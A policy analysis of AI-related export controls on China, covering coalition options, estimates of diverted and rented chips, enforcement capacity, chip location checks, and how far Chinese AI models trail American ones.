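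The Gulf states show that side payments can win cooperation. G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems as it sought American partners, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia highly value access to more chips because they have cheap energy and money to invest.

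The Gulf states sell large amounts of oil to China and would not want to join a public embargo. Their cooperation will probably consist of promises by particular companies about particular data centres. American officials can check such promises more easily than a general policy, but other Gulf companies remain free to serve Chinese customers until Washington reaches a deal with them too.

### The June shutdown and dependence on American technology

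A club that offers access to American technology is attractive only if members trust Washington to keep providing it. The June 2026 directive against Anthropic's newest models damaged that trust. European customers lost access to Fable 5 for nearly three weeks, although nobody had accused their governments of misusing it. Washington could do the same again.

The shutdown turned a general European worry about American technology into a practical one. A hospital or software company that relies on a hosted American model now has to plan for losing it within hours. The safest backup is an open-weight model, because nobody can withdraw it. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so American controls on access may send some allied customers to the developers that an embargo aims to slow.

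The shutdown's own effect on government policy is harder to judge, because the dispute over ASML soon raised the same question. On 2 December 2026, Jetten and President Emmanuel Macron spoke in Paris around a summit on Europe's technological capabilities and strategic autonomy. Macron said that Europe "must show solidarity when a member state is subjected to economic pressure", according to Global Times' *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies’ expense*. Two days later Jetten said that Europe must be able to decide its own economic future. Both men could say this without opposing restrictions on China. They objected to American control over European companies, and the same objection would apply to an American decision about who in Europe may use an AI model.

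This makes P in the inequality worth less than Washington might think. Officials can cancel a promise of chips or models by letter, so allies and host countries should discount it, and more heavily after each cancellation.

### Three ways to build a coalition

Washington could extend the MATCH Act's approach and coerce its allies into aligning their controls with its own, negotiate a list of controls with a few suppliers, or create a club whose members receive benefits for adopting common rules. Different countries would join under each approach.

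| Design | Main inducement | Most likely to take part | Most likely to refuse or resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coerced alignment | Threat of American extraterritorial controls | Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, under protest; cloud operators that need American chips | EU governments acting together; makers of robot parts with no American content |
| Negotiated list among suppliers | Shared security aims, and confidence that competitors face the same limits | Japan, the Netherlands and Germany; South Korea if others go first | Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and the Gulf states |
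| Trusted-country club | Reliable access to chips and models | Japan, Singapore and the Gulf states; possibly Malaysia | Countries that value Chinese business more than the benefits, or doubt that the benefits will last |

Coercion would be the quickest way to restrict cloud computing, because Washington can use the chips to put pressure on operators even if their governments object. But enforcement would be weak. An unwilling government may check its exporters' paperwork only as carefully as the law requires, and may not tell Washington what it knows about a suspicious customer. The MATCH Act cannot require that kind of help, and a cloud embargo would need more of it than an embargo on large machines, because a tenant can easily hide behind a local company.

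A negotiated list would suit precision robot parts and the machines that grind them, since a few countries make most of the best ones. European governments already accept case-by-case licensing and control lists that do not name China, so they could join without abandoning their legal principles. They would probably refuse to promise to deny every licence, so the result would be tighter controls rather than a full embargo. Each added technology would make the negotiations longer.

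A club would best suit countries that host data centres, because it would offer them the chips they want in return for checks on tenants. The AI Diffusion Rule included a version of this idea, but it gave countries outside its favoured group no clear way in. A new club would need to publish conditions that Malaysia or Saudi Arabia could meet and protect members' access from sudden changes in American policy. Any government that had made politically difficult changes to qualify under the Diffusion Rule would have lost the promised benefits once Washington dropped the rule. Congress could reduce that risk by writing the benefits into law.

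## How restricted technology still gets through

Even if every important supplier joined the embargo, it would deny China less than it bans. Smugglers and front companies would bring in some of the banned supply, and China would replace part of the rest with its own products or with purchases from countries outside the embargo. The remaining shortfall is the embargo's net denial.

### Net denial

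Net denial can be written as a subtraction:

net denial = supply removed − diversion − replacement

Suppose an embargo blocks 100 units of computing power that China would otherwise have had. Diversion returns 25 of them, so leakage, the share of blocked supply that reaches the target anyway, is 25 per cent. Chinese chipmakers and suppliers in third countries provide another 30 units, which leaves China 45 units short.

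Allied cooperation can reduce both diversion and replacement. If customs officers in more countries halved diversion, net denial would rise to 57.5 units. If allied companies supplied ten of the 30 replacement units and their governments then joined the embargo, net denial would rise to 55 units. Neither step would affect what China makes for itself.

The sum should include only changes that the embargo causes. A Huawei chip that China would have bought anyway does not count as a replacement. If smugglers were already bringing in chips before a ban on renting, only the additional smuggling counts against the ban. Chips also differ in usefulness, because a thousand scattered among dozens of buyers cannot train a large model the way a single cluster can.

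### Estimates of diverted chips

Official American figures cover particular cases. In November 2026 the Justice and Commerce departments counted 17 defendants in six investigations into the smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. In the largest case, prosecutors allege that people linked to the server maker Supermicro sold about $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company in Southeast Asia, and that $510 million worth of them went on to China. A Houston company, Hao Global, has pleaded guilty in a $160 million case, according to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*.

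The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) tried to estimate the total number of chips smuggled into China. It searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' descriptions of their stock implied about 100,000 Nvidia H100s, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. It combined such evidence with press reports to estimate that smugglers brought in about 140,000 chips in 2024.

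Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two methods to estimate how much computing power has been diverted to China, measured in H100-equivalents (the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power). One method starts with indictments and investigative reporting, which together allege the diversion of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI discounts cases that may be false or in which the chips may not have reached China, then scales up the remainder to account for undiscovered cases. It assumes that about a quarter of diversion is discovered, a rate based partly on how often tax evasion and corporate fraud are detected, but allows for a range of 10 to 80 per cent. This method gives an estimate of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

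Epoch AI's other method multiplies the estimated number of dealers in China by their estimated sales and adds an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers, which gives about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000 through the end of 2025, or roughly a third of China's AI computing power at the time.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
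| Aqib Zakaria, for ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

These estimates support each other less than they appear to, because Zakaria built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the diversion on Epoch AI's list, and neither has yet been proven in court.

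Customs records provide a more independent check on smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. At the average price in the Supermicro case, about $31,000 per chip, the difference would represent roughly 100,000 chips. However, some of the servers may have been ordinary ones needing no licence, and two countries' trade figures rarely match exactly.

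The highest estimate comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, whose *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China at more than 1.5 gigawatts, measured by the power they use. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* divides this total by each chip's power rating to get 1.5 million B200s or 2.1 million H200s. The number of chips could be about half as large if the total also includes power for servers and cooling. SemiAnalysis has not published the number of chips behind its total, so outsiders cannot tell whether it includes that power.

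These figures can't be converted into a leakage rate without knowing how many chips China would have bought without the controls, and nobody knows that number. Epoch AI's central estimate implies leakage of 33 per cent if China would have bought 2 million more H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and 11 per cent if it would have bought 6 million more.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, bought Nvidia servers, installed them in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Such rentals were generally legal. American officials suspect that some of the chips also went to China, which Megaspeed denies.

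Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, collects the main press reports. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the American government's request and located about 86,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all the chips after visiting more warehouses, but did not say how many it found there. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers.

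Megaspeed's ownership is also in question. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, describes a network of owners who may have ties to China. The Financial Times reported that Megaspeed had been the Singapore unit of a Chinese gaming group before its buyers renamed it in 2023, and that Alibaba lent it money and took its Malaysian business as security. According to NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates*, server makers had to show Nvidia that their customers had three years of corporate records and no Chinese majority ownership. A company can meet these requirements and still depend on a Chinese lender or one large Chinese customer.

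Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and inspected it with Singaporean officials in June 2025, the same month Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for another eight months. Nvidia says it had Commerce's permission. The Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation but had not announced any charges against Megaspeed by mid-November 2026.

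Governments in the region have opened their own inquiries. Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers sent to Malaysia, and Malaysia is checking whether anyone re-exported them, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026). Indonesian police raided a Megaspeed subsidiary at the FBI's request and found empty racks, according to *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (Soeriaatmadja, 2026). The empty racks suggest that the chips were never installed there, but they do not show where the chips went.

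### Hidden customers and divided work

Renting probably gives Chinese developers more computing power than smuggling does. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips made up about a fifth of China's computing power in November 2026, equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s. Their share of the computing power suitable for training the most advanced models was higher, at a third, because rented chips sit in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. ChinaTalk calls these figures illustrative.

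American hardware also leaves traces in finished models. Before training, a program fills a model with random numbers, whose pattern depends partly on the chip that generates them. Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* explains that Unemployment Labs, a nonprofit research group, recovered traces of those numbers from published weights. Its method correctly identified the hardware used for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it. The method also linked six Chinese models released since April 2026, including Kimi K3, to Blackwell chips, which American companies may not sell to China. It cannot show whether the developers rented the chips or used smuggled ones.

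The remote-access rule of November 2026 may not stop all this renting. DayOne, which runs the two largest sites serving Chinese tenants in the Malaysian state of Johor, earns 69 per cent of its revenue from one company with a short-video platform, which ChinaTalk thinks is probably ByteDance. If BIS interprets its exception for recommender systems generously, much of this renting could continue without a licence. Chinese companies could also rent through intermediaries that hide their identity.

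Other customers could divide their work among data centres that each fall below the rule's threshold of 12 million TPP. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that a single provider can easily check customers' identities, but a customer it refuses can spread its work across other providers. Developers are also getting better at training one model across distant sites, which would make such splitting more useful.

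The largest clusters are easier to find. Three sites in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94 per cent of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants, so Malaysia's cooperation would matter more at first than that of a dozen countries with small data centres. In early November, before the rule took effect, Oracle cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after American officials raised concerns.

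### Replacement and copied files

Foreign availability of AI chips is low. Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Chinese companies can also design chips and have foreign factories make them. The November rule restricts this by making it harder for a factory to treat a chip as uncontrolled. TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea have reportedly paused some shipments to Chinese customers.

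Legal chip purchases have so far replaced little of the computing power that Chinese companies rent. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since sales became legal in December 2025, although Washington has approved far more. Those chips are equal to about 3 per cent of the computing power that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies rent.

Files are much harder to stop than chips. Fortune (2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew hard drives of data to Malaysia, planning to train models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. In another case, prosecutors accused a former Google engineer of copying more than 1,000 confidential files to his own cloud account while secretly working for two China-based companies, and he pleaded not guilty. The files described Google's chips and the software that links thousands of them,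 not a model's weights.

An embargo that stops 99 of 100 chip shipments still withholds 99 per cent of the chips, but a single successful theft of a model's weights lets the thief make as many further copies as he likes, even if the developer blocked every other attempt.

Allied governments can close some of these routes more effectively than Washington can alone.

| Route | What a US-only embargo leaves open | What allied governments could add | What would remain |
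|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion of chips | Ports and warehouses where American officials have no police powers | Searches, customs checks and prosecutions | Countries outside the coalition, and resale inside China, which is legal there |
| Hidden ownership | Company and bank records that foreign governments hold | Compulsory disclosure and a shared list of refused customers | Chinese influence through loans or contracts |
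| Work divided among data centres | Rentals that are each below the threshold | Pooled records of each customer's use | Rentals below a joint limit |
| Foreign availability | Equivalent tools, parts and services from allied companies | Matching controls on those companies | China's own production |
| Copied files | Published models, and models trained abroad and taken home | Better security in data centres and laboratories | Files that China already has |
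| Data centres in the United States | Commercial rentals to Chinese companies | Nothing, because only Washington can restrict them | All such rentals until Washington acts |

Host governments can help without joining an embargo or agreeing with Washington about China. Singapore and Taiwan have both used their own laws to pursue deception. In February 2025 Singapore prosecutors charged several people with fraud, alleging that they had misled an American supplier about the destination of its servers. Megaspeed was not among the companies named in the charges, according to PTI's *Chinese National Charged In Singapore Played Key Role In Megaspeed* (2026). Taiwanese authorities have accused nine people over unauthorised exports of 130 Nvidia servers, 74 of which reached China.

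### BIS's staff and budget

BIS's enforcement unit had $122 million and 299 positions in the 2026 fiscal year, with 25 enforcement officials stationed abroad. Kessler (2026) told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* that these resources were "spread too thin" and asked for $301 million and 669 positions, with 65 officials abroad. Megaspeed's reported imports alone were worth nearly 38 times the unit's 2026 budget.

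The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Export Controls* (2025) that BIS's funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024 and that its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. But 104 of the 182 new positions went to an office that protects American communications technology from foreign suppliers. The licensing office grew from 217 positions to 218, and the enforcement unit from 171 to 247. About 9 per cent of all positions were vacant.

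GAO also found that BIS had no current long-term staffing plan and had last made one in 2016. BIS did not give the other departments that review licences ready access to all the relevant information, and it sometimes removed agreed licence conditions without consulting them. Poor access to information would matter for a cloud embargo, because officials judging a tenant would need to combine company records, intelligence and technical data. The Commerce Department accepted GAO's recommendations.

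Inspections after delivery are rare. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 174 checks on about 1.79 million exports to China and Hong Kong in the 2024 fiscal year, or about one for every 10,000. Most of those exports were not advanced chips, so the ratio exaggerates the gap in inspections. Of 642 checks that BIS selected over five years, 99 remained open in its records, including 23 that officials had never carried out. Officials also did not put the Chinese parties in 13 unsatisfactory checks on a watch list until the auditors intervened.

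BIS increased its penalties from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Its largest recent settlements include $252 million from Applied Materials, a toolmaker, and $95 million from Cadence, which makes chip-design software. Such penalties are effective against companies with assets and a reputation in the United States, but a front company can close before anyone fines it.

Enforcement depends as much on political will as on staff numbers. After pressure from President Trump, Nvidia has reinstated Jensen Huang, who resigned as its chief executive during the Megaspeed scandal. According to ChinaTalk, it is uncertain whether Commerce will enforce the November rule.

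### Checks by suppliers and operators

With so few officials, BIS relies on companies to check their customers. In November 2026 Nvidia told data-centre operators that 51 per cent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. Under that limit, an operator with 15,000 B200s, as many as in Datasection's deal with Tencent, could rent 7,350 of them to Chinese companies, about 22 times the amount for which BIS requires a licence.

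Fear of penalties may achieve more than formal checks. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that server makers told customers there they could not deliver existing orders, and that banks had paused some data-centre loans. Suppliers can act within days, but they also cut off legitimate customers in countries whose support an allied embargo would need.

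Even an in-person inspection may not reveal whether chips have been diverted. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants used substitute servers to deceive auditors.

### Verifying where a chip is and what it does

The proposed Chip Security Act would require companies to verify that advanced AI chips stay in authorised locations, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). One way is for a trusted computer to send the chip a request and measure how long it takes to get a reply, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware.

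No signal can travel faster than light, so the time a chip takes to answer a computer sets a maximum distance between them. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, and light takes about 17 milliseconds to make the round trip. If a chip answers a computer in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it cannot be in Shenzhen. A slow answer is less conclusive, because network congestion also causes delays. A chip that stops answering may have moved, broken down or lost its connection.

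Location checks would therefore help mainly against diversion rather than renting. With them, Nvidia could have quickly identified which of Megaspeed's chips needed inspection. The checks depend on the security of the key and software on the chip, which a government might have the resources to attack.

Checking what a chip is doing is harder. Ansari rates 20 proposed mechanisms by how close they are to use. Providers' billing records already show how many chips a customer uses and for how long. Programs can use signs such as power consumption and network traffic to distinguish AI training from other work with about 95 per cent accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested these programs against customers who disguise their work. Electricity meters can reveal a large cluster but cannot by themselves distinguish AI training from climate modelling.

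The most ambitious proposal is a meter inside the chip that counts operations and could stop the chip at a licensed limit. Nvidia's H100 already has performance counters, but engineers designed them to find faults, not to stop an owner from falsifying the count. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop a secure version, and that widespread use would take another four years. If work began now, such meters would become common between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, and chips sold before then would not have them.

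An allied cloud embargo would thus have to rely on customer checks and billing records for some years. Ansari suggests designing hardware to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, because no chip can be made completely tamper-proof. That approach requires inspectors to check the chips and a host government to let the inspectors in.

### Which technology leaks most

Of the three technologies, machine learning leaks the most. An embargo cannot recall published know-how or open-weight models, and distillation, which trains a new model on a closed model's answers, transfers some of the closed model's abilities. Restricting closed models can still withhold their newest abilities for a time if developers protect the weights and detect attempts to collect answers in bulk.

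Smuggling is less common for robots, mainly because China has less need for it. An embargo on humanoids would reduce China's supply very little. An embargo on factory arms would reduce it more at first, leaving China about 130,000 robots short in the first year. If Chinese brands kept growing at their 2025 rate and demand did not change, the shortfall would be only about 13,000 in the fourth year. Precision screws and gears would be easier to divert than whole robots.

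Rented computing power should leak least, because the customer needs access to the chips throughout the work and the operator can end that access immediately. A cluster large enough to train an advanced model also needs a building, thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Chatham House argues that controls on hardware alone will largely fail because AI has outgrown a policy centred on chips. But the traces of Blackwell chips in recent Chinese models suggest that their developers still highly value the best hardware.

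Current American policy does not make full use of this advantage. Chinese companies can still rent computing power in the United States, and smaller rentals abroad need no licence. A ban on renting would also make smuggled chips more valuable, so it would reduce Chinese access overall only if enforcement against diversion improved at the same time.

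## How much an embargo could slow Chinese AI

An embargo slows Chinese AI only if it leaves a shortfall after diversion and replacement. Under simple assumptions, losing all the computing power they rent abroad would set Chinese developers as a group back two to six months, and the companies that rent the most would lose more time. By most measures from 2026, the best Chinese models are already three to seven months behind the best American ones.

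### What developers do with computing power

Pretraining builds a model's general abilities by having it predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents and adjusting its weights to reduce the errors. The largest runs use thousands of linked chips for weeks or months. GLM-5.5, the next flagship model of the Chinese developer Z.ai, will have about 3 trillion parameters, according to the Reuters report *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). That is four times as many as the 750 billion in the model Z.ai has been upgrading in the meantime.

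Before committing to a run of that size, researchers test ideas in many smaller ones to decide which designs and data to use. These smaller runs can use scattered or older chips, so an embargo on large clusters affects them less.

In post-training, the developer trains the pretrained model further on worked examples and tasks with checkable answers to make it good at particular jobs, such as programming. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that other companies' models matter most at this stage, because their answers can serve as training data. He therefore expects American measures against this practice, called distillation, to delay upgrades of existing models, and limits on rented computing power to delay the next flagship models.

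Companies use the same chips to train models and to serve customers, so a company short of chips has to choose between training its next model and running the current one, which earns the money for the next. Moonshot's Kimi K3 takes a lot of computing power to run. The blogger thezvi noted in *On Kimi K3* that Moonshot reported all its test scores at maximum effort, which typically means generating much more text per task than the leading American models do. A chip shortage could therefore limit what Chinese customers get from a model even if its test scores stay high.

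### A simple estimate of the delay

Suppose that the computing power used by the leading developers grows g-fold every year, and that an embargo divides a Chinese laboratory's computing power by k. If the laboratory's supply then goes on growing at the same rate as everyone else's, it will return to its old level after t years, when g^t = k. Taking logarithms gives

t = ln k / ln g

If the embargo leaves a laboratory with a third of its computing power (k = 3) and the frontier grows fourfold a year (g = 4), the delay is 1.10 / 1.39, or about 0.8 years. Each halving of the laboratory's computing power delays it by the time the frontier takes to double.

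*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that demand for AI computing doubles every six to ten months, so g lies between about 2.3 and 4. The table gives the delay for both ends of that range.

| Share of computing power the laboratory loses | k | Delay if the frontier doubles every 6 months | Delay if it doubles every 10 months |
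|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 1.25 | 2 months | 3 months |
| One third | 1.5 | 3.5 months | 6 months |
| Half | 2 | 6 months | 10 months |
| Two thirds | 3 | 9.5 months | 16 months |
| Nine tenths | 10 | 20 months | 33 months |

ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips provide a fifth of China's computing power. If so, losing all of them without replacement would delay Chinese AI by two to three months. ChinaTalk puts the share at a third for computing power suited to training the most advanced models, which would mean a delay of three and a half to six months. Replacing some of the lost computing power would shorten the delay. For example, a laboratory that loses two thirds of its computing power but replaces a quarter of the loss is left with half of what it had. At the faster growth rate, this cuts its delay from 9.5 months to six.

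Del Sozzo and colleagues also estimate the performance gap between Nvidia's best data-centre chip and the best one that American rules let controlled countries buy. Nvidia's best chip had 23.6 times the performance of the best permitted one, and they calculate that a loosening of the rules would reduce this ratio to 3.54. If Chinese laboratories could get only as many chips as their rivals, the formula would give delays of about 27 and 11 months respectively at the faster growth rate. These are upper limits, since a laboratory can partly make up for weaker chips by using more of them, though this requires more electricity and more complicated networking.

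### What the estimate leaves out

The formula describes a single cut followed by normal growth. A ban on new chips instead leaves a laboratory with the chips it has, so it falls behind only as its rivals add more. If the laboratory's computing power grows h-fold a year while the frontier grows g-fold, it falls a further 1 − ln h / ln g years behind each year. With g = 4 and h = 3, that is about two and a half months a year. If its computing power stops growing, it falls a month further behind every month. Stockpiles postpone this loss. A laboratory cannot stockpile rented computing power, so a cloud embargo takes effect as soon as the operator ends the contract.

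Better algorithms let a developer get the same result from fewer operations. A Chinese laboratory that finds a way to halve the computing power it needs makes up one doubling time, or six to ten months. Its gain over rivals lasts only until they learn the method, which may happen quickly if the laboratory publishes it, as Chinese developers often do. Published American methods also help Chinese developers.

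A developer also needs less computing power if it trains on a stronger model's answers (distillation) or starts from somebody else's open weights, because it skips part of the work that the formula counts. Restricting either computing power or distillation therefore makes the other more valuable to Chinese developers. Closing off both at once would probably delay them by more than the sum of the delays from closing off each one alone.

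Laboratories can also pool their chips. If three equal laboratories each lose two thirds of their computing power and combine what is left, the joint laboratory has as much as each of them had before, so its next flagship model need not be delayed. But China would then have one such programme instead of three, with fewer teams trying different ideas. Beijing could encourage such mergers, though it would have to persuade fierce commercial rivals to share their methods.

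The record so far suggests that these workarounds are substantial. By the same formula, a lag of seven months corresponds to a laboratory with about 45 per cent of the leader's computing power, if the frontier grows fourfold a year. The researcher Nathan Lambert thinks the American advantage in computing should have produced a larger gap. In a summary of his views, 4o4-ai quotes him as surprised that the best closed models did not pull further ahead, especially from the second half of 2025 on. Lambert adds that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores, so tests may not measure part of the expected gap.

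### Reported delays since November 2026

On 26 November 2026, a week after BIS's remote-access rule took effect, Reuters reported that Z.ai had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, citing two people familiar with the matter. One of them partly blamed American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Z.ai then hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but this person thought the new limits on computing power could delay the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

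A person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the company expects the interval between its major releases to grow from about six months to twelve or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. HeadTopics' *US Chip Curbs and Distillation Crackdown Slow Chinese AI Models*, a fuller summary of the report, gives the dates behind the six-month figure: Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. At that pace, Kimi K4 would appear in January 2027. Moonshot internally estimates that without computing power abroad, it would appear around the middle of that year.

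The formula gives a delay of six months for a laboratory that loses between a third and a half of its computing power. Moonshot may lose more. It rents the computing power it trains on and prefers foreign providers, and the same source said that capacity inside China could not make up the shortfall. If every later interval between releases also lasted a year, Moonshot would fall another six months behind its old schedule with each release, a cumulative delay that the formula for a single cut does not capture.

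These accounts all come from people who spoke anonymously, not from measurements, and each side has reasons to slant the story. Employees of a laboratory that is running late may prefer to blame an outside cause rather than a technical failure. People close to Moonshot may hope that reports of hardship will win licences from Washington or chips from Beijing. But a company seeking investors has reason to play down hardship, and thezvi relays a Bloomberg report from the summer that Moonshot planned to list its shares in Hong Kong within six months. American developers benefit if people believe their safeguards work.

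The rule gives existing operators until 17 February 2027, so it cannot explain much of a delay that had already happened in November. Safeguards against distillation, or ordinary trouble with a model four times as large as its predecessor, fit the dates better. Z.ai still released a smaller upgrade, GLM-5.4, on 23 November, and says a new design lets this model match others with two to three trillion parameters.

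The rental market gives some evidence that does not depend on insiders. The hourly rental price of Nvidia's B300 chip fell by 7 per cent between the end of October and 24 November, from $7.72 to $7.19, according to an index that The Business Times cites. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* mentions a Bloomberg report of spare capacity in Asian data centres. Both would be expected if operators had begun turning away Chinese tenants before the deadline. Neither shows how much computing power those tenants lost or where they went next.

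Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend most on Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, while other Chinese developers train on a mix of Nvidia and Chinese hardware. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3. Tencent and probably ByteDance are also heavy users, through large contracts in Japan and Malaysia. Z.ai and DeepSeek are less exposed because both have been adapting their software to Huawei's chips, although the Reuters report suggests that Z.ai still needs computing power that the rule covers.

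Moonshot has responded by looking for more computing power to rent in Europe and planning to approach Chinese chipmakers, according to HeadTopics. BIS's rule applies to data centres in Europe as well as Asia, but European operators have less experience with Chinese tenants and with American checks on them. Moonshot's search is therefore an early test of whether an embargo can work without European governments.

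### How far behind Chinese models are

Measuring the gap in time avoids some of the difficulty of comparing scores. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched or exceeded an open-weight model's score on the Progress Index, published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, to when the open-weight model's weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November 2026, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level in early September. DeepSeek's R1 had been 130 days behind at release, and Kimi K3 had been 95 days behind.

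By 3 December the same Kimi model was 93 days behind, although it had not changed. On this measure a lag grows by a day every day until a better model comes out, so the figure depends on the date, and a delayed release would increase it. If neither Moonshot nor its competitors released a better open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro would be about four and a half months behind in mid-January 2027, when Moonshot would have released K4 at its old pace, and about ten months behind at the end of June.

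Raschka points out that companies may reach a given score with private models before they release anything. American laboratories keep stronger models unreleased, and Chinese ones may too, so comparing public models can overstate or understate the gap between the two countries' laboratories.

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into its Capabilities Index, on which Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In a later estimate, from May 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, had lagged by an average of four months, or eight points on the index, since January 2026. Tom's Hardware cites another Epoch AI comparison, which found Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5.

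A lag measured in points does not convert neatly into months. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, eight points should equal about seven months, not four. Because the best models improve in jumps, a lag measured soon after a jump can be many points but only a few months.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) applies the logic of the delay formula to the length of the tasks that models can complete. In its analysis of data from METR, which measures this, closed models handled tasks 1.74 times as long as open models did, and the length doubled every five and a half months for closed models. That implies that open models lag by about 4.4 months. Mozilla also finds that the length doubles faster for open models, every 3.9 months, which would mean they are catching up. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its estimate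 of the lag is close to Epoch AI's.

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared the hacking skills of open-weight models with those of older closed models. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that in these tests GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, whereas the gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. UK AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found GLM-5.2's overall abilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. That puts GLM-5.2 about six months behind at its release in June 2026.

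The gap looks wider on the hardest tasks. In ExploitBench, UK AISI and CAISI's joint browser test of July 2026, Kimi K3 never gained full control, while the best closed models did so on about half of the 41 tasks. The Decoder gives the average scores as 32.2 per cent for K3 and 76.2 per cent for the leading American models. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3's overall cyber rating has a wide margin of error because it is based on this one benchmark.

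Public tests probably overstate the abilities of Chinese models, because developers can prepare for them. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, many companies, including American ones, buy training data for the benchmarks on which they trail, and GLM-5.3 is probably a narrower model than its leading American rivals. The 17-benchmark analysis also found that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, but on Raschka's measure R1 has a longer lag than either of Moonshot's later models, so even the direction of the trend depends on the choice of test.

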